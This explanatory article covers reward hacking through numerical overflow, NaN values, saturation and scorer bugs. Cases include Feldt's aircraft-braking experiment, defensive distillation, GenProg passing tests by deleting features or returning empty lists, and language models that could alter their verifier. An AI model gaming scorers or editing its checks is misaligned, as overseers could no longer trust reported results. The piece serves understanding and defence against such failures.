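# How numerical overflow and scoring-code bugs let optimising systems collect high rewards without solving the task

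## How a score is computed and how computer arithmetic can fail

Reward hacking occurs when an optimising system gets a high score without doing the task its designer intended. The system may be an evolutionary algorithm that breeds robot controllers, or a language model being trained on mathematics problems. In both cases a computer program calculates the score, and that program can be wrong. A sum may be too large for the memory allotted to it, a division may have no defined result, or a crashed test may be recorded as a pass. When such an error gives a useless candidate a high score, the optimiser keeps that candidate. Researchers have encountered such cases since the 1990s, first in simulated evolution and more recently also in language model training.

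### The scoring loop

An optimiser is any procedure that tries candidates, such as designs, programs or written answers, and favours those with better scores. The code around the scorer, called the harness, runs each candidate and collects its output. The scorer turns that output into a number or a pass or fail, and the harness records the result. The optimiser then builds new candidates from those that scored well, and the loop repeats, often many thousands of times. Unless a person checks the candidates, the recorded result is the loop's only measure of quality.

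In an evolutionary algorithm, the scorer is called the fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand accounts from the field, gives the example of a legged robot. The fitness function measures how far the robot walks before it falls, and the algorithm breeds the next generation from the controllers that travelled farthest. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs, works the same way but uses a language model to make the changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains that the language model rewrites some of the better programs in the current population. Deterministic code, which the user typically provides, runs each new program and scores it, for example by counting the edges in a graph or measuring the density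 of a packing. The higher-scoring programs become the parents of the next round.

Reinforcement learning adjusts a single system instead of breeding a population. A language model writes answers, a scorer rewards some of them, and training makes similar answers more probable. When the scorer is an ordinary program, researchers call it a verifier and the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that most open reasoning models now rely on this method.

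DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, set out the version that made it popular. For a mathematics problem the model must give its final answer in a fixed format, for instance inside a box, so that a rule can check it. For a programming problem the harness compiles the model's code and runs it against prepared test cases. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and what counts in training is an answer's advantage, its reward relative to the group:

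advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the scorer gives 1 to one of the 16 answers and 0 to the other 15. The mean is 0.0625 and the standard deviation about 0.24, so the rewarded answer has an advantage of about 3.9 and each of the others about −0.26. The formula has no term for whether an answer is right, so the rewarded answer has the same advantage even if the scorer accepted it by mistake.

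DeepSeek-AI chose fixed rules over a learned judge for reasoning tasks because it had found learned judges susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training. But the code that applies those rules can have bugs. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, call the verifiers for mathematics and code exact, which is fair in comparison with learned judges but overstates how reliable the software is. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of a set of rewritten answers, although all were equivalent to the reference. Such errors mostly reject good answers, which slows training but doesn't reward bad ones. Reward hacking requires false positives, which are wrong candidates that the scorer accepts. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, notes that an optimiser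 can find false positives through repeated feedback alone, without access to the scorer's source code.

### Scoring bugs and misspecified objectives

A scoring bug is an error that makes the scoring code compute something other than what its author intended. For example, an optimiser might plan delivery rounds using a scorer that is meant to give more points the less time the van spends on the road. If the loop that adds up the driving times stops one leg early, a round with legs of 10, 15 and 60 minutes counts as 25 minutes instead of 85. The optimiser will then favour rounds that leave the longest drive until last.

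Once the loop is fixed, the total is correct, but a van can still score well without delivering a parcel. If it never leaves the depot, its total is zero minutes, the best possible score. This is a misspecified objective, a score that the code computes as intended but that measures the wrong thing. The author has to reconsider what to measure, because correcting a line of code won't help. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a real example. Researchers wanted a simulated robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one, and rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without any stacking.

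A flaw in a simulator can be hard to classify as one fault or the other. Lehman and colleagues separate misspecified fitness functions from exploited software or hardware bugs, but one of their cases could belong to either group. William Punch worked with physicists on a search for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, scored by the physicists' own energy model. The algorithm placed all the atoms at the same point, where the model gave a very low energy. When the physicists complained that this violated the laws of physics, Punch's team asked why the physicists' model allowed it. Lehman and colleagues classify the case as misspecification, which is right if the physicists had correctly coded a formula that holds only for atoms some distance apart, but the code had a bug if they meant it to handle every arrangement.

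Krakovna and colleagues go further and treat all exploited simulator bugs as misspecification. They count the training environment as part of the task specification, so a robot that slides along the ground by exploiting a flaw in the simulated physics reveals a false assumption by the designer, "a failure of abstraction". In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), a sequel to the 2018 collection, Dharna, Lu and colleagues distinguish gaming a training signal from breaking an environment's constraints, but they call their categories "somewhat overlapping". The score itself does not show which kind of fault produced it. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which applied AlphaEvolve to a problem in algebraic geometry, mentions apparent perfect scores that could come from a weak test suite or a defect in the scoring system.

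A workable test is to ask what the programmer wanted the faulty line to compute. The answer may be unclear for a simulator, as with the carbon atoms, but it is rarely unclear for arithmetic, since a programmer who adds 1 to 255 wants 256, not 0.

### Integers of fixed width

Computers usually store an integer in a fixed number of bits. Eight bits can represent 256 values, which range from 0 to 255 without a sign or from −128 to 127 in the usual signed format. A result outside the range is an overflow, and the hardware or programming language has to substitute something else.

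When an integer result is too large to store, most processors keep the lowest bits and drop the rest. In an unsigned 8-bit integer, 255 + 2 is therefore stored as 257 − 256 = 1. This is called wraparound, because the number restarts from the other end of its range. In a signed 8-bit integer, 127 + 1 becomes −128. Some graphics and signal processors offer saturation instead, which replaces any result beyond the limit with the limit itself, so 255 + 2 gives 255.

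Wraparound and saturation can produce very different scores. Suppose a scorer counts a robot's collisions in an unsigned 8-bit integer, and fewer collisions are better. Under wraparound, a robot that collides 256 times gets a count of 0 and ties with a robot that never collided. Under saturation, the count stops at 255, the worst possible value, so the robot still scores worse than a careful one. A robot with 5,000 collisions also gets 255, so the score can't distinguish between the two.

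However, saturation can give a wrong answer where wraparound gives the right one. If 200 + 100 − 100 is computed in the same format, saturation stops the sum at 255, and subtracting 100 leaves 155. With wraparound, the sum becomes 44, and subtracting 100 wraps it back to the correct result, 200. Additions and subtractions that wrap give the correct final result whenever that result fits the format, while saturation permanently discards the excess.

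A wrapped number can look plausible. NumPy's *Data types*, a manual page for a widely used Python numerical library, gives the example of 100 to the power of 8. The result is correct in 64 bits, at 10,000,000,000,000,000, but in 32 bits it is 1,874,919,424, which is still a large positive number. Python's own integers grow as needed and do not overflow, so a scorer can become vulnerable when a programmer moves a calculation from plain Python into NumPy for speed. OpenSSF's *CWE 191*, a page of secure-coding guidance, shows that adding 1 to a NumPy integer at its 64-bit maximum changes its sign, and that Python prints a warning but keeps running.

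Other languages handle integer overflow differently. Java wraps, MATLAB's built-in integers saturate, and Swift raises an error unless the programmer asks for wrapping. The C standard leaves signed overflow undefined, so a programmer cannot rely on any particular result. Rust by default stops the program in a debug build and wraps silently in a release build, so an overflow that would halt a scorer during testing can go unnoticed in the long optimisation run.

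### Floating-point numbers

Programs usually store fractions and very large quantities as floating-point numbers, which work like scientific notation, with a sign, a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Single precision uses 32 bits and holds about 7 decimal digits, while double precision uses 64 bits and holds about 16.

| Format | Largest finite value | Every whole number exact up to | Result beyond the largest value |
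|---|---|---|---|
| Signed 32-bit integer | 2,147,483,647 | 2,147,483,647 | Wraps, saturates or stops the program |
| Unsigned 32-bit integer | 4,294,967,295 | 4,294,967,295 | Wraps, saturates or stops the program |
| Single precision | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 16,777,216 | Infinity |
| Double precision | about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ | 9,007,199,254,740,992 | Infinity |

Computers store a limited number of digits, so they have to round almost every result. The fraction 0.1 has no finite binary form, and in double precision 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004. A scorer that tests whether this sum equals 0.3 will reject a correct answer. The gaps between neighbouring representable numbers also widen as the numbers grow. In single precision, 16,777,216 + 1 gives 16,777,216, so a penalty total that rises one point at a time stops increasing there. In double precision, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶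 gives 0. If that 1 was the amount by which a candidate broke a rule, the scorer reports no breach.

Very small results can also be rounded to zero, which is called underflow. The smallest positive number in double precision is about 4.9 × 10⁻³²⁴, so the product of 400 factors of 0.1, which should be 10⁻⁴⁰⁰, becomes 0. This is often harmless because the true value was tiny anyway, but a later step may divide by that zero or take its logarithm, which produces an infinity. A scorer that treats zero error as an exact match will also accept an inexact answer if its error is small enough to underflow.

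When a floating-point result is too large to represent, it becomes infinity rather than wrapping around. In double precision, for example, 10²⁰⁰ × 10²⁰⁰ gives infinity, which ranks above every finite number. An infinite score puts a bad candidate first if the system is maximising something like distance travelled, but last if it is minimising an error. Programmers also use infinity on purpose. For a problem about touching cylinders, Georgiev and colleagues mention a possible scorer that counts the contacts and gives any illegal arrangement a score of minus infinity.

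Operations with no sensible result, such as infinity minus infinity, zero divided by zero and zero times infinity, return NaN ("not a number"). Nearly every later sum or product that includes a NaN is also NaN. A comparison such as "greater than the limit" is false when the value is NaN, so a check meant to reject values above the limit can let NaN through.

The advantage formula can easily produce a NaN. If all 16 answers to a question earn the same reward, each reward equals the mean and the standard deviation is zero, so the formula as DeepSeek-AI prints it divides zero by zero. The version in Gupta and Joshi's survey adds a small constant to the denominator, so the advantages are 0 instead of NaN. That constant does not protect against infinities. If one answer in the group scores minus infinity, the mean is also minus infinity, and that answer's deviation from the mean is NaN. The standard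 deviation is then NaN, and so are all 16 advantages.

### Four places where a score can go wrong

A candidate's behaviour becomes a recorded result in four steps. In the delivery planner, a simulation supplies travel times, arithmetic adds them up, a comparison checks the total against the driver's working limit, and the harness records the outcome.

A score can go wrong at the first step, the simulation. If the digital map gives a mountain road a length of zero, the van crosses it with a travel time of zero, and the later steps correctly process a false number. Scorers for language models don't simulate travel times, but they also depend on outside input, usually a reference answer or a set of rules. Arunkumar and colleagues measured the effect of a fault in that input. They scored explanations of access-control decisions, in which a list of rules allows or blocks an action, and deleted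 one rule from the scorer's copy of one list. The scorer then decided wrongly in 10.1% of 124,416 possible situations, although the code that applied the rules was sound. The researchers add that no audit can detect such a gap without the true list.

The program then does the arithmetic, which can overflow. An unsigned 8-bit integer can only hold values up to 255, so a total of 260 minutes wraps to 4, and the program records the longest round of the day as the shortest. An experiment on braking aircraft went wrong when a very large force overflowed and the program recorded it as zero.

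A scorer can compute a total correctly and still compare it wrongly with the limit. If it holds the total in hours and the limit in minutes, it compares 9 with 480 and accepts a nine-hour round that breaks the eight-hour limit. Tolerances, which scorers need because of rounding, can also cause errors. Gupta and Joshi report a mathematics checker that accepts an answer off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or more.

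Finally, the harness can misreport a candidate that the scorer never properly examined. If the planning program crashes and the harness records the missing time as 0 minutes, the crashed program ranks first. Similarly, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how mathematicians work with AlphaEvolve, notes that generated programs sometimes got high scores by returning an unexpected type of data to the evaluation function. The programs AlphaEvolve evolves cannot change that function, but some training set-ups for language models let the model change the verifier or its surroundings, which Gupta and Joshi count among the entry points for error. A model with such access can get a pass for work that would have failed the original check.

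## Overflow recorded as a small force: the aircraft-arresting experiment

In 1997 Robert Feldt, a researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, used an evolutionary algorithm to write programs that brake landing aircraft. He expected good programs to take many generations, but nearly perfect ones appeared almost at once. Lehman and colleagues, whose 2018 collection Feldt co-authored, attribute this to an overflow. In their account, the braking force grew too large for the simulator to store, so the simulator recorded it as zero, which earned no penalty. In 2002, however, Feldt had written that the programs returned NaN, the floating-point value for an undefined result. Either fault could give a top score to a program that would wreck a real aircraft. The two faults need different fixes, and neither account includes the code needed to determine which one occurred.

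### The braking task

In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Feldt (1998) described an experiment to test whether genetic programming, an evolutionary algorithm whose candidates are computer programs, could produce more varied versions of a program than human programmers do. Engineers who need very reliable software sometimes run several programs written for the same job and take a majority vote, so that the others can outvote a faulty one. Voting helps only if the programs fail on different occasions, and programmers with similar training tend to make similar mistakes.

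The programs controlled an arresting system on a runway. An incoming aircraft catches a cable attached to two drums of tape, and brakes on the drums slow the aircraft down. After every 10 metres of cable, the program calculates the brake pressure for the next 10 metres from the length of cable already out and how fast the drum is turning. A simulator, originally written in C but by then in Java, calculated the aircraft's position, speed and deceleration and the forces in the system every 62.5 milliseconds.

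Feldt judged each landing on four criteria. The aircraft had to stop within 335 metres, preferably close to a target distance. The force on the cable or tape could not exceed 360 kilonewtons, and the pilot's deceleration could not exceed 2.8 times the acceleration of gravity. The force on the aircraft's hook had to stay below a structural limit that depended on the aircraft's mass and speed.

These limits are hard to satisfy together, because the aircraft weighed from 4,000 to 25,000 kg and the program did not receive the mass as an input. Stopping the most energetic aircraft in the specification (88.1 million joules) within 335 metres requires an average force of about 263 kN. The same force on a 4,000 kg aircraft would subject the pilot to about 6.7 g.

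Each violation carried a penalty. If an aircraft ran past 335 metres, the program received 80% of the maximum penalty for that criterion, plus up to 20% more depending on the aircraft's remaining speed. A program that nearly stopped the aircraft therefore scored better than one that hardly braked, so the evolutionary algorithm could build on partial successes. In half of the settings Feldt tried, even a successful stop received a few penalty points if the aircraft stopped far from the target distance. He added up the four penalties for each landing, and then the totals for 25 landings with different masses and speeds.

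A perfect program scored zero, but so did any program that avoided the penalties for another reason. When a scorer starts from zero and adds points for each violation it detects, a fault that stops it from detecting violations gives a bad program a better score. With 1,000 programs and 200 generations, one run involved about five million simulated landings, so nobody could watch more than a tiny sample of them.

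### A worked example of wraparound

The following example, which does not reproduce Feldt's code, shows how an enormous force could pass such a check. Suppose a simulator stores the force on the aircraft, in whole newtons, in an unsigned 32-bit integer, whose largest value is 4,294,967,295. If the true force is one newton more, the integer wraps around and the simulator stores 0. That force would decelerate a 10,000 kg aircraft at about 43,800 g, more than 15,000 times the pilot's limit. But the scorer reads 0 N, calculates a deceleration of 0 g, and gives no penalty for the cable, the hook or the pilot.

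No real brake could exert such a force, but an evolved program only has to output a number for the brake pressure. Unless the simulator caps that number, a few multiplications can make it enormous.

Most overflowing forces would still fail the test in this example. A force of 4,295,967,296 N would be stored as 1,000,000 N, well above the 360,000 N limit. Only stored values from 0 to 360,000 pass, about one in 12,000 of the values an unsigned 32-bit integer can hold. If the overflowing forces were spread evenly over the range, a program would rarely benefit, and it would need the same luck on all 25 landings for a perfect score.

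A signed integer makes the exploit much easier. A force of 3,000,000,000 N is above its maximum of about 2.15 billion and wraps to −1,294,967,296 N. A person who saw that number in a log would suspect a fault, but if the scorer checks only whether the force exceeds 360,000 N, every negative number passes. If overflowed values were spread evenly, about half would be negative and pass, some 6,000 times as many as with the unsigned integer. Any force between about 2.15 and 4.29 billion newtons passes, a range wide enough to allow for the differences between 25 aircraft.

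However, this kind of overflow explains the scores on only three of the four criteria. If no force acts on the aircraft, it crosses the 335-metre mark at full speed and the program incurs the overrun penalty. To score almost perfectly, the program must also have stopped the simulated aircraft. That could happen if the simulator used the true, enormous force to update the aircraft's speed and a separate, overflowing calculation to record the stress. Lehman and colleagues place the fault in the force calculation for the moment when the hook attaches to the cable, and say it gave zero only some of the time. Ordinary braking could then have stopped the aircraft, but they do not explain what did.

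### Overflow or an undefined value

Lehman and colleagues cite Feldt's 1998 paper for the story, but the paper doesn't mention it and describes only the set-up and the results of the final experiment. This omission is weak evidence against the incident, because researchers in the field seldom published such episodes. Lehman and colleagues attribute this partly to a convention of reporting only the final, successful experiments. They gathered their material by writing to the field's mailing lists and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions.

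Feldt had already published an account by then, in *An Interactive Software Development Workbench based on Biomimetic Algorithms* (2002). He tells the story twice, as an example of how evolution can expose faults in the software around it, and quotes another researcher, Peter Bentley, who complained that "the bugs are never reported in any publication".

In this version, the evolved programs returned NaN at a particular point in the simulation. The simulator did not handle exceptional values correctly and treated the braking as a success, achieved "without expending any energy". Soon every program in the population used the exploit. Feldt found the fault by tracing one simulated landing step by step. He then corrected the simulator, reviewed it for similar faults and restarted the experiment. He does not mention overflow or a force of zero.

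In the 2018 version, whose title mentions floating-point overflow, numbers too large to store "roll-over" to zero. But standard floating-point numbers overflow to infinity, which would have brought the maximum penalty. According to Feldt's 1998 paper, the evolved programs could calculate with floating-point numbers, so a zero must have come from some further step, such as conversion to an integer.

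Java's rules for that conversion narrow the possibilities. A floating-point number too large for a 32-bit integer becomes the largest such integer, 2,147,483,647, so a single conversion saturates instead of wrapping. NaN becomes 0. The table shows the value that each of six calculations would give a scorer that penalises any force above 360,000 N.

| Calculation | Stored force | Penalty? |
|---|---|---|
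| Floating-point overflow, such as 10²⁰⁰ × 10²⁰⁰ in double precision | Infinity | Yes |
| Java converts 10³⁰ to a 32-bit integer | 2,147,483,647 | Yes |
| Java converts 10³⁰ to a 64-bit integer, then to a 32-bit integer | −1 | No |
| Java multiplies 65,536 by 65,536 as 32-bit integers | 0 | No |
| Java converts NaN to a 32-bit integer | 0 | No |
| The simulator keeps NaN as a floating-point number | NaN | No |

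The result is −1 because the 64-bit integer stops at its maximum, whose lowest 32 bits are all ones, and those bits represent −1 in a signed 32-bit integer. In this case, every sufficiently large force would pass. If the incident happened while the simulator was still a C program, other results are possible, because the C standard does not define the result when a floating-point number is too large for the integer type. The 1998 paper does not give a date for the move to Java.

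The evolved programs had several ways to produce a NaN. All could add, subtract, multiply and divide, and some could also use the sine and exponential functions (Feldt, 1999, *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*). Dividing zero by zero would produce a NaN, unless the system replaces such divisions with a safe value, as some genetic programming systems do. A program could also reach infinity, which in double precision takes only the exponential of 710, and then subtract infinity from infinity or take the sine of infinity.

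That last route would partly reconcile the two accounts. A program could have overflowed to infinity, turned the infinity into NaN and passed the NaN to the simulator, which then converted it to an integer force of 0. The 2018 version would then be right about the overflow and the zero, and would have left out only the NaN between them. No source describes this sequence, so it remains a guess.

NaN also accounts better for the aircraft that stopped. In his 1998 paper, Feldt reports that the final tests counted a failure when a value exceeded its limit, and that comparison is always false for NaN. If the scorer used similar tests during evolution, a NaN could have passed the stopping-distance check as well as the three force checks. If the simulator kept moving the aircraft only while its speed was above zero, a NaN brake pressure that made the speed NaN would have ended the simulation as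 if the aircraft had come to rest. This is a reconstruction, but it would fit Feldt's remark that the programs achieved the goal without expending energy. In the settings that penalised distance from the target, a NaN position could have made the total penalty NaN too, and the effect would then depend on how the algorithm ranked such a score.

The 2002 account is the stronger evidence on the cause. Feldt wrote it about five years after the event instead of 21, for readers interested in software faults, and he gave the exact value that the programs returned. His account also explains a perfect score with fewer extra assumptions. However, Feldt also co-authored the 2018 collection, which its authors describe as fact-checked, and he may have remembered details that he had left out earlier. In both versions, the programs scored far too well too soon because of a number the simulator could not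 handle, but it is uncertain whether that number ever overflowed.

Other details of the 2018 version also differ from the earlier sources. Lehman and colleagues place the arresting system on an aircraft carrier, but Feldt's 1998 and 1999 papers and his doctoral thesis, *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), place it on a runway. The runway is almost certainly right, because Feldt took his requirements from a US Air Force specification, and the Air Force has no carriers. Lehman and colleagues also mention good results with heavy bombers, but the aircraft in the published experiment weighed at most 25,000 kg, less than a third of the empty weight of a B-52. Feldt may have used heavier aircraft in his first attempts. The carrier detail does not affect the arithmetic, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the anecdote's wording.

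### The simulator as a single point of failure

The restarted experiment shows how difficult the task was without the exploit. Feldt ran the algorithm five times for each of 16 settings and kept the best program from each run. He then tested each of these 80 programs on 10,000 landings. The best program failed 392 landings and the worst failed 3,609, with an average of about 1,299, or 13%. Many programs braked light, fast aircraft too hard, and many failed to stop the heaviest, fastest ones in time. By contrast, the suspicious programs of 1997 had done very well with heavy aircraft.

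The 10,000 landings would not necessarily have exposed the original fault. Feldt used the same simulator to evolve the programs and to test them, so a program that exploited an error during evolution could have exploited it again in the test. More test cases help when a program has learned to handle only the 25 landings it was scored on, but the extra cases all run through the same code. Voting would not have helped either, because three programs that all return NaN at the same point agree with one another.

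Feldt reported in the 1999 paper that none of the 400 programs he had evolved by then exceeded the 360 kN limit on the cable. He suggested that the cable might be stronger than necessary and that a cheaper one might do. The check on the limit could also have been broken, particularly since the simulator had previously recorded overflowed forces as small ones. Feldt's explanation is still plausible, because even the most energetic aircraft needs an average force of only 263 kN to stop within the permitted distance.

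Feldt discovered the exploit because the scores were too good for such a difficult problem. He would have had less reason to trace a landing if the fault had improved them only slightly. He later built a testing method on the idea that evolution can find faults in software. In the 1998 paper he warned that the evaluation environment must be free from errors, because it judges every program and is therefore "a single point of failure", but he did not mention that his own simulator had already failed in this way. He compared the environment to the written specification that human teams share when they develop separate versions of a program, where one mistake can mislead them all.

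## Infinity, undefined values and missing results read as success

Many scorers, including Feldt's, check only for signs of failure and accept any candidate that shows none. For example, they reject a candidate if its error is too large, if two numbers are out of order or if a test program reports a problem. Some failures pass these checks because a NaN error never counts as too large, an empty list has no numbers out of order, and a program that crashes may report nothing.

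### Comparisons with NaN and infinity

Suppose a scorer should accept any candidate whose error is at most 0.01. The programmer can write "reject if the error exceeds 0.01" and accept the rest, or "accept if the error is at most 0.01" and reject the rest. The two rules agree for ordinary numbers, but if the error is NaN, both comparisons are false, so the first rule accepts the candidate and the second rejects it. A programmer who swaps one rule for the other while tidying the code will see no change in any test that uses ordinary numbers.

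If the scorer averages the error over 1,000 test cases and a candidate produces a NaN on just one of them, the average is NaN. The candidate then passes under the "reject if" rule, however badly it did on the other 999.

Tests for exact equality are safer. NaN does not equal anything, not even another NaN, so a scorer that accepts only outputs equal to the reference rejects NaN.

An infinite error is greater than 0.01, so both rules reject it. But scorers often use a relative tolerance, such as 1% of the larger of the two numbers, and infinity can pass that check. If the correct answer is 50 and the candidate returns infinity, the difference and the tolerance are both infinite. Infinity is less than or equal to infinity, so even the "accept if" rule accepts the answer. If the scorer instead divides the difference by the larger number, it computes infinity divided by infinity, which is NaN,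 and whether the answer passes again depends on how the programmer wrote the comparison.

### Choosing the best of several scores

An optimiser also has to compare candidates. Python's built-in `max` function keeps the first score in a list and replaces it whenever a later one is greater. No score is greater than NaN, so a NaN at the start of the list wins. NaN is also not greater than any score, so it loses anywhere else in the list. The winner can therefore depend on the order in which the algorithm created the candidates.

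NumPy's `argmax` function returns the position of the highest value in an array, but if the array contains a NaN, it picks the NaN instead. In an example from NumPy's documentation, given an array of NaN, 4, 2 and 3, `argmax` picks the NaN, while `nanargmax`, which ignores NaNs, picks the 4. Goodman (2009), in *argmin and argmax*, a message to the NumPy mailing list, showed that `argmin`, which looks for the lowest value, also picks the NaN. A candidate with a NaN score can therefore win whether the optimiser is maximising a reward or minimising an error.

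| Scores | Operation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NaN, 1, 2 | Python `max` | NaN |
| 1, NaN, 2 | Python `max` | 2 |
| NaN, 1, 2, NaN | NumPy `argmax` | Position of the first NaN |
| NaN, 1, 2, NaN | NumPy `argmin` | Position of the first NaN |
| NaN, 1, 2, NaN | NumPy `nanargmax` | Position of the 2 |
| 1, NaN, 3 | Python `sorted`, highest first | 1, NaN, 3 |

The last row matters for evolutionary algorithms that sort the population and keep the top part. Python's sorting method checks for neighbours in the wrong order. Ordering comparisons with NaN are false, so it finds none here and never compares the other two scores with each other. The list stays unchanged, with the score of 1 first, then NaN, then the score of 3.

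Ignoring NaN can also fail. `nanargmax` raises an error if all the scores are NaN, and NumPy's documentation warns that the results "cannot be trusted" if the list contains only NaN and minus infinity. The function replaces each NaN with minus infinity, so the two tie and it can return the position of a NaN. This mixture could occur early in a search if the scorer gives minus infinity to illegal candidates and the remaining calculations produce NaN. According to the manual page *cupynumeric.nanargmax*, NVIDIA's similar function for graphics processors raises the all-NaN error only if the user has turned on a compatibility setting. Otherwise it returns a default value, and a search that would have stopped under NumPy continues.

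Published accounts of a NaN score winning a real search are hard to find. Feldt's 2002 account comes closest, but his simulator treated the NaN as a success before the algorithm compared the programs, so the scores it compared may have been ordinary zeros.

### Saturated scores

A score can be a perfectly ordinary number and still carry no information about which candidate is better. Many scoring models end with the sigmoid function, which squeezes any input into the range from 0 to 1:

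sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The exact result is about 0.999999998 for an input of 20 and about 0.9999999999999 for 30. For 20, the computer adds e⁻²⁰, about 0.000000002, to 1. The next single-precision number above 1 is about 1.00000012, so the sum rounds to 1 and the score is exactly 1. The same happens for 30 and every other input above about 16.6. In double precision, the limit is about 36.7.

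Rounding has saturated the scorer, so it outputs 1 for both candidates and cannot rank them, although their inputs of 20 and 30 were far apart. If all 16 answers in one of DeepSeek-AI's groups score 1, none has an advantage and the model learns nothing from the question.

Precision is much better at the lower end of the range, because floating-point numbers are packed far more densely near 0 than near 1. The sigmoid of −20 is about 2 × 10⁻⁹ and that of −30 about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴, and single precision can store both. A scorer that calculated the probability of failure directly, as sigmoid(−x), could therefore still distinguish the two candidates.

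Saturation also removes the slope. Some optimisers calculate how a slight change to each input would affect the score, then move in the direction that improves it. The slope of the sigmoid is sigmoid(x) × (1 − sigmoid(x)), which in single precision is 1 × 0 = 0 for an input of 20. With no direction to follow, the optimiser stops, as it would at the best possible solution.

### Defensive distillation

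In 2016 this effect made a defence for image classifiers look much stronger than it was. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly so that a neural network mislabels it. Many attacks calculate the gradient, the slope of the network's output with respect to each pixel, and change the pixels that do most to cause the wrong label. Researchers often judge a defence by how rarely attacks succeed, so they can mistake an attack that has stopped working for a network that resists it.

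The defence, called defensive distillation, came from Nicolas Papernot and colleagues. A classifier first calculates a raw number for each label, called a logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

probability of label i = e^(logit of i / T) / sum of e^(logit / T) over all labels

T is the temperature, normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, such as 100, then trains a second network of the same shape at the same temperature, using the first network's probabilities as labels. The defender then sets T back to 1 and uses the second network.

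That last step causes the saturation. During training the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger, and at T = 1 the softmax no longer scales them down. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the total size of the logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one.

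Suppose that in an ordinary network the correct label's logit is 5 higher than that of its only rival. The rival then has a probability of about 0.7%. If distillation widens the gap to 500, the rival's probability is about 7 × 10⁻²¹⁸. The smallest positive number in single precision is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores 0, and the correct label has a probability of exactly 1. The gradient also rounds to 0, so an attack that follows it has no indication of which pixels to change, and stops.

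In the original tests, distillation cut the attack's success rate from 95% to 0.5%. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also withstood the fast gradient sign method, a quick attack that shifts all pixels at once in the directions given by the gradient.

The same month, Carlini and Wagner showed that a small repair to the attack defeated the defence. They divided the logits by T before applying the softmax, which restored the gradient, and made two other minor changes. On handwritten digits, the repaired attack made the distilled network assign the attacker's chosen label to 96.4% of images, up from 0.45% before the repair, by changing about 36 pixels on average. The repaired attack succeeded on only 86% of images against an ordinary network, though Carlini and Wagner caution that the comparison is not entirely fair,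 because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three attacks, each of which minimises a different measure of how much the image changes. Against distilled networks, all three succeeded on 100% of the images tested, for both digits and small colour photographs. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) explains that these attacks use the logits, which don't saturate, instead of the softmax output.

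Rounding does not explain every failed attack. One version of Papernot's attack already used the logits, so its gradients did not vanish, yet it also failed on distilled networks. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the attack giving changes in a very unlikely label's logit as much weight as changes in a likely label's, and to distillation enlarging these irrelevant changes. The fast gradient sign method kept failing even after they divided the logits by T, and they could not explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* later reported that attacks much simpler than Carlini and Wagner's could also get past the defence.

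The choice of temperature shows how a faulty evaluation can guide a design. The original tests had found that attacks succeeded less often as the temperature rose, and that 100 was the hardest setting to attack. To the extent that attacks failed because of rounding, choosing the temperature by this measure meant selecting for more rounding. Nobody intended to exploit the test, and no automatic optimiser was involved, but the choice still favoured temperatures that scored well on a faulty test.

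*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, notes that defensive distillation can count as gradient masking, which hides the gradient from the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. It also mentions that Papernot and colleagues addressed numerical instabilities in the original defensive distillation method in a later version.

Carlini and Wagner advised researchers to find out why an attack fails before crediting the defence, and to test each defence with attacks designed to break it. Credible evaluations are now routinely required to include such adaptive attacks. Carlini and Wagner also proposed a check that needs no gradient from the defended network. The evaluator creates strong adversarial examples on an undefended network and tries them on the defended one. Distilled networks failed this test as well.

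### Empty outputs and deleted answers

Some scorers never receive a number. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) introduced GenProg, an evolutionary system that repairs faulty software. It changes a program at random and scores each variant by the tests it passes. The tests were often written by programmers for their own use, and GenProg found many ways to pass them without repairing the program.

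Weimer (2013) listed several examples in a conference talk, *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*. In an early one, the automated repair tool GenProg was given a small web server with a security hole in its handling of POST requests, which send data to the server. The five tests covered only other functions, such as fetching a page, and GenProg fixed the hole by removing support for POST requests altogether. When the researchers added a sixth test, GenProg produced a good repair.

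MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a faulty sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in sorted order. GenProg made the program return an empty list every time. Such a check typically fails a list if any number is larger than the next one. An empty list has no pairs to compare, so it passes. The list 3, NaN, 1 would also pass, because neither "3 is greater than NaN" nor "NaN is greater than 1" is true. The ordering check worked as intended, but the objective was misspecified because the tests also needed to check that the output contained the same numbers as the input.

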